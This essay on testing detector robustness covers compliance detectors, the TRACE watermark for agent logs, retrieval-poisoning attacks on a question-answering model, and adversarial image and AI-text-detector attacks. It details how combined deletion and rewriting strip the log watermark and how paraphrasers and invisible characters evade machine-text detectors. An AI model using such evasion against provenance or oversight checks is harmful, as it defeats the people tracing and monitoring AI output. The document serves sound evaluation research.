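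Suppose a tester deletes the most suspicious part of 100 files that a detector had correctly flagged, and the detector stops flagging 60 of them. Inspection shows that 50 of the files are now harmless. The detector correctly stops flagging 45 of these but still flags five, which are now false alarms. The other 50 files are still malicious, and the detector misses 15 of them. The true attack success rate is therefore 15 out of 50, or 30%. Without new labels, the tester would have reported a rate of 60% and counted the five false alarms as signs of robustness.

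How much checking is needed to confirm that a label still holds after a deletion depends on what the label describes. If it describes content, such as whether a program is malicious or a reply leaks data, deletion can easily change it, so someone must run the program or read the reply again. Chen and colleagues took this precaution in their test of security agents by making sure that another route to the proof remained open. If the label describes origin, such as whether a language model wrote a text, deletion does not change it. Half of a machine-written essay is still machine-written, although the detector has less text to analyze.

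Once the labels are correct, the deletion arm shows how much the attacker's disguise contributed. If the detector stops flagging 16 of the 50 malicious files after overwriting and 15 after deletion alone, the new content added very little.

### Deleting the rule from a compliance check

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, used deletion to test which part of the input a group of compliance detectors depends on. Companies use these detectors to check whether a scenario breaks a written rule. The input contains both the rule and the scenario. For example, the rule might require personal data to be erased within 90 days, and the scenario might describe a company that kept it for 400 days. Whether the scenario is a violation depends on the rule, so a working detector must use both.

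The Internal Compliance Score, the paper's main detector, uses the internal activations of a small language model as it processes the text. The difference between the average activations for compliant and violating examples defines a direction, and a new case's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The paper reports AUROC in 20 domains, including data protection, finance and online platform policies, with the score rebuilt for each version of the input.

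| Version of the input | Mean AUROC | Domains with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 | – |
| Rule deleted | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Words of the rule shuffled | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Rule from another domain | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Scenario deleted | 0.563 | 19 of 20 |

Deleting the rule did not change the score. In an ordinary robustness test that would be a good result, but here it means that the detector finds violations equally well with no rule to violate. The last row is the positive control. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the part that does matter and showed that their test could detect a loss, so the zeros above it aren't simply due to an insensitive test.

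The control shows only that the test can detect a collapse. The test might have missed a drop of one or two points in a domain with few test cases. On two larger models, deleting the rule did cause a significant drop in 2 of the 20 domains, although Sadhu and colleagues call the effect negligible.

A more serious problem is that the detector may not have needed the rule on these cases, because the tone of the scenarios reveals the answer. A score built to separate positive from negative movie reviews reached an average AUROC of 0.914 on the same task. The researchers rebuilt the detector without the rule, so the null result shows that the detector didn't need the rule to do well on this benchmark. A detector might still use the rule where the scenario alone isn't enough.

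They tested that possibility with 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. Under one rule the first scenario is a violation and the second isn't, and under the other rule the answers are reversed. Neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the answer by itself, so a detector that ignores the rule can only guess. The original score had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, and a new detector trained on these cases reached at most 0.67. A language model scored 0.51 when it had to answer in one word and 0.85 when it could reason step by step. The 0.85 comes from about 40 sets and a single prompt, so it shows that the task is solvable but not how reliably. The low scores on this benchmark are the stronger evidence that the fast detectors don't combine rule and scenario.

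The audit also covered commercial and open guard models, which screen text for violations. Two of them, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, work from a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule, so deleting it couldn't have affected them. Their unchanged verdicts are as uninformative as those of a monotone detector in a test of false confirmation. A third, Latent Policy Guard, receives the rule and correctly identified the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct, it changed its verdict in only 7.1%.

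Sadhu and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which removing the violated policy from the input changed the correct verdict to "safe". Two guards switched to that verdict only 64% and 36% of the time.

### A watermark whose two signals fail separately

Deletion and overwriting can defeat different parts of a detector. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for the logs of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. A company might resell another developer's agent as its own. It stores the logs and can edit them before anyone checks the agent's origin, so the watermark has to survive those edits.

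TRACE puts two signals in each log. The first is in the agent's choice of action. At every step, a secret key and the content of the previous step determine a random draw among the available actions, without changing how likely the agent is to take each one. Anyone with the key can repeat the draws and check that the logged actions match them more often than chance would explain. The second signal is the number of records after each decision. The watermark sometimes adds a redundant record, in a pattern that depends on the key and the step's position but not on the step's content.

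The detector expresses each signal as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for an unmarked log, and fires if either exceeds 2. Gao and colleagues tested it on logs of tool use from the ToolBench benchmark. In the deletion attack, the reseller deletes records of what the tools returned. In the rewriting attack, a language model replaces the logged actions with other plausible ones without changing the number of records. The table includes two earlier designs for comparison.

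| Signal | Unedited | 70% of tool records deleted | Strongest rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, choice of action | 11.34 | 4.06 | −3.51 |
| TRACE, number of records | 14.34 | below 2 | 14.34 |
| Red–green watermark | 7.09 | 2.80 | 0.29 |
| AgentMark | 15.85 | 8.67 | −4.04 |

The action signal survives deletion because a missing record corrupts the key for the next step only, and the detector resynchronizes immediately afterwards. Heavy deletion makes the record count unusable, but rewriting doesn't affect it.

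The negative scores help to separate lost evidence from forged evidence. An edit that only destroyed the action signal would leave a log that looks unmarked, with a z-score near zero. Rewriting pushed the score to −3.51, which loss alone is very unlikely to do. The replacement actions are by construction ones that lost the secret draw, so they count against the watermark. The results can't show how much of the drop to zero came from each effect, because deletion removed tool records and left the actions in place, while rewriting replaced the actions. A matched deletion arm would blank out the same actions that the rewriter replaced.

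Gao and colleagues also combined the attacks. Neither deletion nor rewriting alone defeated the detector at any strength they tested, but together they did when the reseller deleted 70% of the tool records and rewrote at least 60% of the steps. The score also fell to 1.81, just under the threshold, with 50% deleted and 80% rewritten. The attacks interact, so measuring each one separately would attribute no lost detections to either. Rewriting eliminates the action signal but leaves the record count unchanged, while heavy deletion eliminates the record-count signal but only weakens the action signal. The verdict changes only when the z-scores of both signals are below 2.

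These are real evasions because the label describes a log's origin, and a heavily edited log still came from the same agent. Gao and colleagues argue that a reseller wouldn't edit a log that heavily because it would no longer be useful to customers. That is plausible, but it depends on how closely customers read their logs.

### Shortened inputs and neutral filler

A common objection to deletion tests is that shortened inputs are unnatural. A reply that stops in the middle of a field may be unlike any input the detector has processed, and the detector's verdict may flip for that reason, regardless of what the missing part contained. This could explain RADAR's false alarms on 50-word passages. The Internal Compliance Score is also sensitive to text order. It is measured at the last word, and its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.668 when the rule came after the scenario instead of before it. A deletion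 that changes how the text ends could therefore alter such a score without removing anything relevant.

Retraining the detector on shortened inputs, as Sadhu and colleagues did when they rebuilt their score for every version, means those inputs are no longer unlike its training data. But the result then describes a new detector, so a company can't use this method to evaluate the one it has deployed.

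Alternatively, the tester can fill the gap with neutral text of the same length. In the opening example, "Notice posted." has as many characters as "Access denied.", so the tester can compare "Notice posted. Ticket 4471." with the plain deletion. If the scanner fires on the shortened reply but not on the filled one, the missing refusal probably didn't trigger it.

Replacing deleted text with filler only probably avoids forging evidence, because filler is an addition and no text is neutral for every detector. Repeated words are easy to predict, which may raise the score from a detector of machine-written text. Ordinary program code used as filler can lower a malware score if the classifier counts harmless features as evidence that a file is safe. If the detector is monotone, deletion can't cause a flip, so any flip in the filled version must come from the filler.

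A tester can measure the filler's own effect by adding it to inputs without deleting anything. The test has to include positives as well as negatives. Filler that lowers the score does not change the verdict on a negative that the detector already leaves unflagged, but it may stop the detector from flagging a positive. If scores are available, they show the effect in both directions.

It also helps to use several kinds of filler that are unlikely to share a side effect, such as the shuffled rule and the rule from another domain in the compliance audit. Sadhu and colleagues describe three of their conditions as identical in length, so plain deletion can't be one of them unless something filled the gap. Either way, the deleted, shuffled and substituted versions came within 0.001 of each other in AUROC, so neither input length nor the choice of filler is likely to explain the result.

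## How to tell a robust detector from an attack that did nothing

A detector can pass all three controls and still score well only because the attack was bad. The attack software may have left the inputs unchanged, or changed them in ways unlikely to work. The tester may also have edited only one of the two classes, which can hide damage to the other.

### Counting the edits that were made

An edit that finds nothing to alter in a text can't change the detector's verdict on it, and averaging over all texts then dilutes the edit's effect. If the edit changes a share e of the texts,

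average loss = e × loss on the texts that changed.

In Shill and Nandi's study, the number edit lowered Binoculars' true positive rate by 3 points but changed only 53% of documents. If human and machine texts contained numbers equally often, the rate fell by about 6 points (3 ÷ 0.53) on the edited documents. Two spelling edits left 34% and 22% of documents unchanged because they contained no words to change.

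*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) withdrew an earlier ranking of attacks partly because of this problem. The study tested a language model that answers questions from three passages retrieved by a search program, after a simulated attacker had rewritten some of them. A right answer that turns wrong in this test is equivalent to a detector's flipped verdict. One attack swapped names, another altered numbers and another inserted negations. When the software requested changes to all three passages, the number attack changed all three in 6% of runs, the name attack in 29% and the negation attack in 37%.

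Fasolino therefore sorted the runs by how many passages had actually changed. The fooled rate below is the attack success rate on questions the model answered correctly from unedited passages.

| Passages changed | Runs | Fooled rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% to 1.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 25.0% to 47.6% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 40.1% to 66.5% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 51.5% to 92.0% |

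In the top row, the software requested an edit but found nothing to change. The 418 runs include questions the model had already got wrong, which the fooled rate excludes. A rate of 0.4% must be a single flip among roughly 220 to 290 clean-correct runs, because two flips would require more than 418 runs. That flip could easily be noise, since the model didn't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

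Scoring by requested edits would have made equally harmful attacks look different. When the software requested a change to one passage, the number attack made it in 41% of runs and the negation attack in 57%. Suppose that either attack fools the model 35.7% of the time when it does change a passage. The number attack would then score about 15% and the negation attack about 20%, only because the negation attack could make the requested edit more often.

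The earlier version of the study had the opposite fault, a control that wasn't empty. It calculated the number of passages to change as max(1, ⌊3p⌋), where p is the requested fraction, which returns 1 even when p is zero. The control therefore contained an altered passage, and correct answers fell from 115 to 102. Any loss measured from that baseline left out the damage done by the first altered passage. In the repaired version, the software checks that the two prompts are identical before it runs a control, and correct answers differ by only one (115 against 114).

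The rise from 35.7% to 72.0% is less certain than the contrast with zero. Fasolino couldn't assign the number of changed passages at random, because it depended on what each passage contained, and questions about passages full of names and numbers may be easier to disrupt however many are changed. The study also covers only one small model and 37 distinct questions. It counts the model as "fooled" when it refuses to answer. With three changed passages, the model refused in 62.9% of runs and repeated the attacker's false content in only 15.2%.

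An untouched input can also make an attack look better than it is. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a small network to detect images that someone had altered to fool an image classifier. They then simulated an attacker who tries to fool both networks by increasing a weighted combination of their errors:

(1 − σ) × classifier's error + σ × detector's error.

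The weight σ lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 1, the attacker can succeed by leaving the image unchanged. The detector then flags nothing, which is correct because there is nothing to detect.

Metzen and colleagues dropped every image that the classifier still labelled correctly. On the rest, a detector trained only on simpler attacks did little better than chance at some settings of σ, while one trained against this attacker stayed above 70% accuracy at every setting. A tester who uses this filter should also restrict the attack to clean-correct images. Otherwise, an untouched image that the classifier already mislabels would count as a successful attack, and the classifier mislabelled 8.7% of unedited test images.

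Sometimes an edit disappears before it reaches the detector. Shill and Nandi tried a cleaning step that strips invisible characters from a text. It restored 97% of the affected documents exactly, and all nine detectors returned to their clean performance. The cleaning step protects the system as a whole, but the result does not show how the detectors handle invisible characters, because they never received them. The tester should count edits in the text the detector receives.

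### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

An attack can change every input and still miss weaknesses that a better attack would find. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training an image classifier. Standard training corrects the classifier's error on each image directly, while reinforcement learning rewards it for guessing the right label. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

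| Attack | Standard training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, a common gradient attack | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD-CE, a stronger gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, a random search | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD images made against the standard classifier | 5.8% | 8.3% |

A gradient attack repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Under PGD, reinforcement learning appears to make the classifier eleven times as accurate, but the advantage nearly vanishes under the other attacks. (The attacks don't all measure the size of an edit in the same way, so the comparison to make is between the two columns.)

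In the last row, PGD images made against the standard classifier cut the other classifier's accuracy to 8.3%. In the same experiment, images made directly against the other classifier cut its accuracy only to 48.8%. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without, because they could also use images made against another model. So PGD failed to find images that fool the other classifier, even though such images existed. Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients. Successive attack steps pointed in similar directions on the standard classifier, but on the other classifier they were small and often pointed in conflicting directions.

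Zou and colleagues report all of this, although their abstract leads with the rise from 5% to 56%. They also found a gain that held up better. When they added altered images to the training, reinforcement learning scored 36.3% under APGD-CE, compared with 24.9% for standard training, and 32.4% under the random search, compared with 19.6%. Even the reinforcement-learning classifier scored lower on borrowed images (22.6%) than on PGD images made against it (46.9%), so its PGD score is inflated too.

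Weak attacks can also make text detectors look robust. After one pass through an ordinary paraphrasing program, Binoculars still detected 68% of machine texts. Shill and Nandi cite work by Ranganath and Ramesh in which a paraphraser trained to evade detection reduced the detection rate to an average of 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Restricting what the attacker may write can also hide a weakness. For three of the 16 held-out rules in Fujiyama and Shamim's study, the forgeries worked when the attacker was assumed to have broader access but failed when the assumed access was narrower.

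### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by modifying the defended classifier so that a successful edit must exist, then running the attack that the defence's developers had used. If the attack finds no successful edit there, its failure against the original classifier is poor evidence of robustness.

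They call this the binarization test because the modified classifier has only two labels. Most neural-network classifiers have a large part, f*, that turns an image into a list of features, and a small final layer that turns the features into a label. The test leaves f* alone and replaces the final layer. For each test image x and budget ε, the tester

1. makes many copies of x with small random changes, well within the budget, and at least one copy x_b that differs from x by exactly ε;
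2. runs x and all the copies through f* to get their features;
3. trains a new final layer, g, that answers 0 for x and the lightly changed copies and 1 for x_b, and skips the image if g can't separate them perfectly;
4. attacks the new classifier h(x) = g(f*(x)) and records whether the attack finds an image within the budget that h labels 1.

Since h(x) = 0 and h(x_b) = 1, x_b is always a valid solution. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds a solution, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

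Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Better attacks have broken all 13 defences. In the test of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found a solution for only 4% of images, because a programming error let some of the classifier's internal settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and let the attack take more steps, it found a solution for 100% of images. The same attack reduced the defence's accuracy from the published 60% to about 1%.

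Three of the defences also use a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack on such a defence must change the classifier's label without setting off the detector, so the tester plants an image that the detector accepts in the regular version of the test.

That version has a gap. The developers tuned the detector for the original classifier, and it may hardly ever fire on the modified task. An attack that ignores the detector could then pass, because a dormant detector would not stop it. The inverted test closes this gap by reversing the detector's verdicts. The tester plants an image that the detector rejects, and the attack must change the label and also set off the detector. If the detector rarely fires, an attack that ignores it will rarely do this by accident. An attack has to pass both versions. (The inverted test can't be run on a detector that never fires, because there is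 no rejected image to plant.)

The original attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues targeted only the classifier. It scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that targets both the classifier and the detector, which scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test also missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. When the classifier had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on unedited images. Restricting the attack to clean-correct images would remove these accidental corrections. In the other evaluation, the planted problem was so easy that random edits solved it more than 75% of the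 time.

The test problem can also be too hard. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences. A low score therefore shows that a better attack may exist, but the one tested may still be good enough to break the defence. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the problem and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. Because this could let any attack pass, they also compare the attack's score with that of random edits.

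Later work has concentrated on ranking attacks. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, a benchmark that gives every attack the same limit on model queries and scores how close the attack comes to the smallest edit that fools the model. They tested 102 techniques, found five programming errors in attack code, and showed that different implementations of the same attack could give inconsistent results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents the benchmark as a way to choose an attack, with one score for each model and an average across models.

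AttackBench estimates the smallest edit from the best result of all the attacks it tests. If every attack misses a smaller edit, the best of them still gets a perfect score. The binarization test avoids this problem because the tester knows the solution in advance. It also tests the attack on the particular defence being evaluated, which matters because an attack with a high average on AttackBench may still fail against a new defence.

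A tester can also plant a weakness in a rule-based scanner, which has no final layer to replace. The tester adds a rule known to be forgeable, then checks that the attack forges it. Fujiyama and Shamim's forging program met this requirement when it forged more than 10,000 public rules.

### Random edits of the same size

A random edit shows how much of an attack's success comes from choosing the edit well. The tester changes each input by the same amount as the attack does, but without using information about the detector. Zaro's intrusion-detection study included such a control, in which the direction of each change was random.

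If the attack flips many verdicts and random edits flip few, the attack exploits a real weakness. If both flip many, the detector is unstable, and ordinary changes such as image compression may also flip its verdicts. If random edits flip more verdicts than the attack, the attack is probably broken. If both flip almost none, the detector may be robust or the attack may be ineffective, and testing the attack on a detector with a planted weakness can help show whether it works.

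The random edits also need as many attempts as the attack. If one random edit has a 1% chance of flipping a verdict, the chance of at least one flip over 250 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or 92%. An attack that queries the detector 250 times and succeeds on 80% of inputs has therefore done worse than random edits, even though 80% is far above the 1% for a single edit. Zimmermann and colleagues match the number of attempts for this reason.

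*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) studies classifiers that convert each input into bits. This conversion is the "binarization" of the title and is unrelated to the test described above. The experiments first measure how random changes affect the classifiers, then test whether a deliberate search can exploit the conversion. Good results on the random changes show only that the classifier is stable under accidental changes.

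A random edit of the same size is harder to make for text. Replacing a fifth of the words with unrelated words would match Shill and Nandi's synonym edit by word count but would destroy the meaning. A fairer baseline for an attack that chooses which words to replace would replace the same number of randomly chosen words with synonyms.

### Editing both classes

Evaders aren't the only people who edit text. Human writers also correct their grammar, change the formatting and paste in text that contains invisible characters. Shill and Nandi therefore calculate AUROC twice, once with the human texts unedited and once with the same edit applied to both classes. Let H and M be the human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after edit a:

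one-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ)).

The next table compares the log-likelihood detector's invisible-character results, described earlier, with those of two other detectors. At the thresholds used, the detectors flag 1% of unedited human texts.

| Detector | Machine texts flagged, before → after | Human texts flagged, before → after | AUROC before | One-sided AUROC after | Two-sided AUROC after |
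|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 21% → 95% | 1% → 98% | 0.752 | 0.996 | 0.576 |
| Binoculars | 74% → 80% | 1% → 62% | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| RADAR | 24% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

All three detectors appear to improve when the tester edits only machine text. The log-likelihood detector scores 0.996 because it can tell edited text from unedited text, which is easy and is not the detector's purpose. On the second corpus, it flagged all 1,440 edited human documents as machine-written.

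This is the opposite of dormancy. A dormant detector gets all human text right because it never flags anything, while the log-likelihood detector, after the edit, gets almost all machine-written text right because it flags nearly everything. In both cases the verdict no longer depends on whether the text is human or machine-written, and a tester who looks at only one class can't see this. Subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate reveals both problems. The difference falls from 20 points to −3 for the log-likelihood detector and from 23 points to zero for RADAR.

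RADAR goes dormant yet appears to improve because the edit raised its scores for machine texts above those of most unedited human texts, but not above the threshold.

Shill and Nandi also measure how far an edit moves each class. They divide the average change in score by the original gap between the classes:

shift of a class = mean of [S(xₐ) − S(x)] over the class ÷ (mean S(M) − mean S(H)).

In one example, invisible characters moved human texts 2.3 units towards "machine" and machine texts only 1.4. If the human average starts at 0 and the machine average at 1, they end at 2.3 and 2.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.1.

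A detector that does better on clean text may be more likely to flag edited human text as machine-generated. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model to judge how predictable a text is, flagged 2% of the edited human texts when it ran on a small model. With the larger models its developers recommend, it flagged 99.9% of those texts, even though its AUROC on clean text rose from 0.828 to 0.854.

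Two-sided AUROC can also make a real attack look milder. Replacing words with synonyms reduced Binoculars' one-sided AUROC from 0.85 to 0.67, but its two-sided AUROC only to 0.80, because the edit also lowered the scores of human texts. Human writers seldom run their essays through a synonym program, so the one-sided figure is more realistic for a teacher worried about evasion. The choice of AUROC doesn't affect the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught, which fell from 74% to 30%.

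It is therefore safest to report the share flagged in each class at a fixed threshold, and to estimate how often real human texts contain the edit. If a share h of them contain invisible characters, the log-likelihood detector's overall false positive rate is

(1 − h) × 1% + h × 98%.

With only one affected text in a hundred, the rate is already about 2%, double what the operator intended.
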